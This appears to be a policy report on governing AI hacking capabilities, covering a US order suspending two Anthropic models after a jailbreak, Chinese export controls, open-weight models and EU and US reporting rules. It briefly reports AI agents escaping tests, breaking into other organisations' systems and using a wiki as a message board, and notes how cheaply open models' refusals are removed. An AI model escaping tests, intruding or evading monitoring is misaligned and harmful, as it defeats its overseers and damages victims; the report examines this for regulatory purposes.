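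CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the two models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks.

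Anthropic believed that a jailbreak had prompted the order. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that the White House was also concerned that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

The department began to relax the order two weeks later, on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the first letter. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users, according to a briefing by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq.

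Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it considered too weak to justify such a drastic step. Before the launch, US officials, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to catch misuse quickly. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

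President Trump's allies in the technology industry also disagreed about slowing releases. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, warned that it would help China, while others thought the caution was justified. Investors complained to Axios that nobody knew which rules would apply to the next model.

A short suspension was defensible. Officials had heard that the safeguards on a model with strong hacking skills could fail, and they couldn't be expected to take the developer's word that the failure was minor. But nationality was a poor basis for the order. The letter would have required a hospital in Toronto to get a licence, but it did not apply to American criminals, for whom the jailbreak would have worked just as well. An order to strengthen the safeguards for all users would have dealt with the danger more directly. The department may not have that power under export law, which concerns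 foreign people and places.

The directive also rested on a new legal theory. Foreign users of a closed model receive only its answers, and using American software over the internet from abroad had not generally counted as an export. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski describe the directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Its quick reversal left the theory's legal limits unsettled.

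Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer keep serving Americans under a similar order, which would also make it easier for the US government to cut off everyone else.

### What it meant for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the developer's home state can revoke that access. The June order followed no published criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. Customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the law had forbidden Anthropic to supply them. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

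The paper compares the directive with two earlier American controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the code and knowledge spread anyway, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Until 2000 it also deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with the United States, while Russia revived its system and China built another.

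GPS is the better comparison for closed models, because foreigners depend on a service they can't copy. Encryption is closer to open-weight models.

An AI equivalent of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, would be very hard to sustain. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which would make it 8 to 43 times higher after three years. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models. The paper therefore advises smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool resources with their neighbours. It also advises them to train and retain skilled people and to keep fixing basic security weaknesses.

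Woodward and Rogoyski published the paper as a draft before peer review because events were moving quickly. Their account of dependence is convincing, but the immediate danger to allies was smaller than it might suggest. They acknowledge that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. A country that lost access to Fable for 19 days could still install patches and monitor its networks.

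An access guarantee would also have to come from the US government, because another letter from the Commerce Department could override any promise by Anthropic. It could, for example, promise allies advance notice and a standing exemption for operators of essential services. Allies would still have reason to prepare alternatives, since a later administration might break the promise.

### China's draft controls

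China may restrict access to its technology too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Six of the AI entries would be export bans and 17 would be licence requirements, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

A Chinese export ban would cover AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts to evade defences or automatically produces variants that escape detection. It would apply if the technology met specified thresholds and could attack critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters of AI technology that helps find vulnerabilities would instead need a licence if the technology met certain benchmarks.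 This leaves defenders a legal route, but the developer of a model that can both find vulnerabilities and do what the ban covers would have to work out whether the model needs a licence or is banned from export.

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep such tools from non-state actors and malicious entities, according to the state-run Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Commercial motives probably matter too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities as mainly a matter of state security.

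Developers would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold as of 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. But four released Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters.

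The ranking test can use measures such as how often people use a model, so it could cover a popular model with little hacking ability. A dangerous model in tenth place could also fall outside the rule when a competitor released a better one.

The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain, so it would probably not stop anyone from sharing copies of a published tool such as ARTEX. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that developers could qualify for automatic licensing if they own the overseas infrastructure.

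The American letter, by contrast, restricted the remote use of closed models. China's approach focuses on transfers that the developer can't reverse, which is easier on foreign customers, but a criminal abroad could use a restricted model remotely unless the developer's own checks stopped them.

The bans and licence requirements were still proposals in early December, after the comment period ended on 15 November. The final scope was undecided on 1 December, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

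One requirement has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign entity, license its use abroad or hand control of it to a foreign owner. Registration lets the ministry see what companies are exporting, but it isn't a licence. The draft may already have influenced developers. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that several Chinese companies have since released models with reduced offensive abilities.

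### What states have agreed so far

Attackers can avoid one country's controls by using a model from another, so there is a case for common rules. The most widely accepted rules on state conduct in cyberspace are 11 norms that a group of UN experts agreed on in 2015. The experts came from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The norms are voluntary, though the General Assembly called on all states to follow them.

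Several norms for how states should behave in cyberspace bear on AI. Under them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations, or support operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. The norm on malicious tools is the most relevant to ARTEX, though it doesn't specify what a government must do about a dual-use program that someone publishes for free. The norm on territory would probably not cover most testing accidents, because a private company's mistake is not usually a wrongful act by a state.

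Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the market for commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. In April 2025 a group of governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states. Under the code, states should regulate the market, oversee their own agencies' use of such tools and hold people accountable for abuse. China did not endorse it at the time. Governments could fairly easily extend the code to AI models sold for authorised attacks, because the companies selling them resemble the firms the process was designed for. Free tools would be harder to include because the code is about a commercial market.

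The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". By mid-October the two governments had made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

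Such notifications could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American computers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. A prompt explanation, with enough technical detail to stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. The US government could give that explanation only if the American company had already reported the accident.

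### Binding developers and checking compliance

Of these measures, only export controls can bind developers directly. An international agreement would normally reach them through national laws.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | How someone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule or letter | Yes | Compare customer and login records with licences |
| China's catalogue, once final | Yes, if they export from China | Compare registrations and licences with contracts and overseas installations |
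| Wassenaar list | Only through national law | Review each member's export rules and licensing decisions |
| UN norms | No | Investigate attacks and publish evidence of state involvement |
| Pall Mall code | No | Review governments' laws, purchases and oversight |
| US-China dialogue | No | Compare incident notices with evidence from victims |

Records work well for a closed model, although some users will hide their location or use someone else's identity. They are much less useful once someone has obtained the weights.

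A treaty limiting offensive cyber capability would be even harder to verify. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither would show whether a model can write exploits. They could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. For example, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July. They would need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, and the developer could give them a weaker version. Governments would also be reluctant to let a rival examine models that their own intelligence agencies use.

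An agreement on incidents is more realistic because victims and security firms have their own evidence, which can reveal unreported incidents. The US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry have both acted on the fear that hacking capabilities will reach the wrong people. The two governments could agree to require their developers to report serious incidents to domestic authorities within a fixed time, and to notify each other when an incident crosses a border. The independent checks that Prime Minister Burnham proposed would be harder to arrange, because the two governments would first have to agree on which experts to admit.

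## Open-weight models

Account checks, export licences and suspension orders all depend on the developer having control of its model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, so restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most attackers for about that long.

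### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can screen requests and close accounts. An open-weight model can run on the user's machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. The classifiers that monitor closed models are separate programs, so a user who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training is part of the weights. But users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Attackers may not even need to retrain a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open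 models refused few requests in its tests, although nobody had retrained them.

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model after release can withdraw the model that day, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's (Z.AI's) GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases. It also ran the models on its cyber ranges.

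| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ranges | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. AISI trusts the range results less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. All the closed models in the table came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April. AISI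 warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match those gains.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

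Kimi K3 also attacked The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, about as far as the second-best model that AISI had tested by April. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. This shows that an open-weight model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would do so.

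The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An attacker without approved access would face those safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. For that attacker, the practical gap between the models is smaller than the gap in their scores.

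Open models have since improved. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. The Zhipu model was probably GLM-5.3, whose weights were published in August. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The two Republican chairmen behind the report want to restrict Chinese models, and an American developer has a commercial reason to warn about cheap rivals. Still, a five-month gap fits AISI's estimate. If the comparison is right, anyone can now download a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

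### What a few months are worth

The gap between closed and open models is the time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers can find them with an open model. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a hospital's software one month after the model's release. The software maker takes two months to write a patch and the hospital takes another two to install it, so the hospital is protected five months after the release. If an equally capable open model comes out after seven months, restricting the closed model has given the hospital enough time. If it comes out after four, attackers have a month to find and use the same flaw.

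Project Glasswing is a rough real-world example. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to patch software, though much of that time went unused. Mozilla used its early access to patch Firefox, but most of Glasswing's findings had still not reached the maintainers of the affected projects by September, when Zhipu's comparable model was already available.

Even with a constant gap, open models also become able to complete longer hacking tasks over time. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a gap of four to seven months means that open models can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can.

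Closed developers may be able to widen their lead over open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The Chinese developers could then train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation explains much of their progress, as the report argues, stricter identity checks for heavy users of closed models could slow the spread of hacking ability, though outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

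### Attacks that used open models

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group, which the security firm calls VAPOR PANDA, using the ARTEX tool with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. From 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike saw attempts to exploit systems in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, which quotes the firm's report. Nineteen of the targets were American, in sectors such as defence, nuclear power and finance.

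iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the intruders after they broke into nine organisations. The AI let a small team attack many targets at once, but it did not run the campaign alone, since a human operator gave instructions in Mandarin throughout. Most of the targets may have kept the attackers out.

The low price of open models makes this approach attractive. ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. AISI calculated that a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, the planning for the intrusion would have cost roughly $1,200 with Claude and $17 with DeepSeek. The actual cost depended on which DeepSeek model the group used and how the group ran it.

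How the group ran the model also matters for regulation. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to its models on its own servers. If VAPOR PANDA used that service, DeepSeek could in principle have detected the attacks and closed the account, which it could not have done if the group ran downloaded weights on its own machines. Keeping a model's weights closed would therefore not always have prevented an attack that used an open-weight model.

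The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used, and the groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often.

### Options before publication

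A government could require developers to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that testers can produce a useful first result within a week of a model's launch. It also shows that a test achieves little without legal force. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. Neither the British nor the American government had authority over that decision.

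Tests of an open model should also be stricter than tests of a closed one, because the developer can't fix the published copies if the testers miss something. The testers need to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further in hacking, since attackers can do both.

Under staged release, a developer would offer the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, watch for misuse and let software makers scan their code. Zhipu took a modest step in this direction with GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights. A three-month delay could extend a four-month gap to seven months, but only if every other developer with an equally capable open model waited too.

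Developers can also reduce a model's hacking ability during training, for example by leaving out material about attacks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and released its newest flagship Qwen model without making the weights available. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from the three companies are weaker at attack and better at defence.

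These releases followed China's October proposal to ban exports of certain AI attack tools, and fear of that ban is a likely motive. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, raised a different concern, that models would become capable of real harm. Alibaba may also have a commercial motive, since customers who want the full model must now use it on Alibaba's terms.

Removing attack material from a model's training data should protect better than teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker then has to teach it a missing skill. But hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, so a strong coding model will keep some of the ability. Retraining a model also costs far less than building one from scratch. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but can't remove the risk completely. It also doesn't affect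 the more capable models that people have already downloaded.

### Hosting sites and bans on use

Many people download weights from large hosting sites such as Hugging Face. A law could require these sites to see test results before they list a powerful model, and to remove versions whose makers advertise the lack of safeguards. This would make casual misuse harder with little burden, but a determined attacker could still get a copy from a site in another country or from someone who already had one.

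Checks could work better at companies that rent out computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Many criminals would have to rent the hardware, and the rental company could verify their identity and close their accounts. However, state-backed groups can buy their own machines, and smaller models run on much cheaper hardware.

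American politicians have focused on who uses Chinese models in the United States. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the ban as covering Chinese-developed AI models in general.

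The House report recommends extending such a ban to federal contract work and removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Trump administration has considered a milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports.

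These measures address the danger that a Chinese model might behave badly inside an American system, which is a reasonable concern when an agent can run commands on a government server. But a ban on government use would not have stopped VAPOR PANDA, which did not need an American agency's permission to run DeepSeek. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because companies build new products from open models. The American coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a buyer who checked only the product's name would not know it was based on a Chinese model.

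### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act exempts models with free and open-source licences from most of its duties, but not models with systemic risk. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, and protect them against theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act also applies to foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, for instance through Hugging Face.

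De Gregorio argues that these duties suit closed models much better. The draft code of practice he examined called for developers to guard their weights against theft, but this protects nobody once a developer publishes them. It also called for monitoring after release, although the developer of an open model can't see what most users do. Investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model, because users can disable identifying marks and choose not to keep records.

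The rules on modification leave another gap. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a large model's safeguards uses too little computing power to count as its provider. The AI Office could restrict the original developer's sales in the EU, but it could not disable copies of the model.

De Gregorio also found the meaning of "free and open-source" unclear. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, published after his paper, settled much of this. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify for the exemption. He mainly proposes restricting specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for serious flaws, and leaving the rest of the model open. This would preserve more of the benefits of openness, but he concedes that it is technically difficult. A downloaded model contains all its abilities in the same set of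 weights, and nobody can reliably restrict just one of them.

### The case for openness

Open models give defenders cheap help. AISI calculated that, on short tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A small security firm could therefore check far more code with the open model on the same budget, and could run it on its own computers to keep clients' private code in-house. Independent penetration testers, whom Anthropic and OpenAI generally exclude from their attack-testing tiers, can use an open model without applying for access.

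Some safety research also requires a model's weights, because it involves examining or changing the model's internal workings. AISI's Model Transparency team does this kind of research. If only developers had the weights of strong models, outsiders would have to rely much more on the developers' accounts of how their models work.

Openness also protects users from decisions by a few companies and governments. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers could do nothing, but an organisation with a downloaded model could have kept working. However, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open models as a fallback carries more political risk than people assume. A government may lose access to future versions if Chinese developers follow Alibaba and withhold their weights.

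Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open models. He argues that depending on Chinese models to run commands on important servers is much more dangerous than the help attackers would get from American ones. He also doubts that restrictions can work, since they would need close cooperation between the United States and China. He wrote this on 1 July, before the ARTEX attacks that autumn, and didn't estimate either danger. His concern about dependence is still a good argument for having American alternatives. An American company could publish an open model after defenders had used the closed version for several months, but attackers would also gain if it was stronger than the Chinese models already available.

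## Standing duties on developers

Most laws on frontier developers require them to write a plan for dealing with severe risks, assess their models against it, guard the weights against theft and report serious incidents to a public body. That body can seek fines from developers that neglect these duties. Some rules also call for an outside evaluator or auditor. The duties continue while people are using the model, so they can reveal dangers that tests before release missed. But the developer writes the plan, runs most of the tests and is often the first to know when something has gone wrong.

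### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the Act.

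The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each developer that signs it to start by writing a safety framework. The framework must divide each risk into tiers, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the developer will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It must also review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident suggests the framework no longer works.

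Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

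For cyber offence, a developer might write a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to attack a chain of hospitals. The developer would study similar past attacks, test the model on a similar network, and estimate how much more likely and more damaging the model makes such an attack. It would then compare the estimate with its own risk tiers. After release, it would watch for signs that the estimate was too low.

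The Code also requires lighter tests at chosen points during a model's life, for instance after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. These could detect a stronger checkpoint of a model already on sale, as happened with Mythos Preview. Developers should also take into account the software that others may build around the model (the harness) and the computing power available to run it. This partly answers Riegler and colleagues' complaint that tests ignore the harness, although the duty falls on the model's developer, not on whoever builds the harness.

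Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Code allows 15 days for serious harm to property. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also expects developers to keep records before an incident occurs, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it.

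### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access for that purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then tell a developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

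Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Companies can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers or refusing to give access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

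Before August, the Commission had trouble getting access to models. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, though OpenAI had already volunteered access to another model in May.

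The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

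On 6 November the AI Office wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic, with tougher questions prompted by the summer's testing accidents, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

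The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is reading the replies, and it had imposed no penalty by early December. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

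The reporting duty has worked only in part. It gave the Commission reports and a legal basis for asking further questions, but the Commission can't rely on it to learn of incidents, having learned of one from a newspaper. Outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported promptly. The Commission's spokesperson would not say, for example, when it had received OpenAI's report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz as a message board.

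### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The Act protects employees who report dangers.

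New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year | Largely the same developers as in California |
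| Cyber events that count | Serious breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Largely follows California's definition |
| Time to report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
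| Outside check | External evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also test | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit; a new state office oversees developers |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Another California bill, SB 813, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, under Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 text. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence if somebody sued over an injury or damaged property. This would have attracted developers that feared lawsuits, but the most reckless ones could have ignored it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress also relies on approved private bodies, but it requires the largest developers to hire one.

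Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Each additional state can bring another deadline and another office to report to, and the same intrusion can be reportable in one place but not in another.

### A $200 million attack

Suppose a criminal uses a closed frontier model to break into a shipping company with offices in Rotterdam, Los Angeles and New York. The criminal picks the target and gives the model instructions throughout, while the model writes the exploits. The attack destroys computers and stops deliveries for two weeks. Nobody is hurt, and the company puts its losses at $200 million.

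The developer would not have to report this as a catastrophe in California. The $200 million in damage is a fifth of the statutory minimum, and a person was supervising the model, which would disqualify the attack even if losses reached $2 billion. If the criminal had typed one goal and walked away, lawyers could argue about whether any "meaningful" oversight remained, but the damage would still be too small. New York's amended law should give the same result from January.

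In Europe, the developer would probably have to report the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It would not matter how much of the $200 million was destroyed equipment and how much was lost business. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the port, the deadline would be two days.

California could still penalise the developer if it had promised monitoring in its published framework but never carried it out. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million, or 0.5% of the shipping company's losses. Under McNerney's original SB 813, a certificate could have helped the developer defend itself if the shipping company sued, because the bill set no minimum amount of damage for that defence.

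California's dollar threshold is an awkward basis for a reporting duty. Nobody knows the full cost of a cyberattack in the first two weeks, and a regulator that wants to warn other companies needs the report before that cost has been calculated. The threshold also excludes attacks like the ARTEX intrusions in South Korea, which exposed personal data but caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A better rule would define incidents by what the model did, such as whether it gave an intruder control of a company's network. Developers would then report more attacks that turned out to be minor, and the state would need people to sort through the reports.

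### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on developers' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

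The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, including for cyber risks, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. They also promised that an internal team would check that this monitoring works, and that an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

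The administration met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

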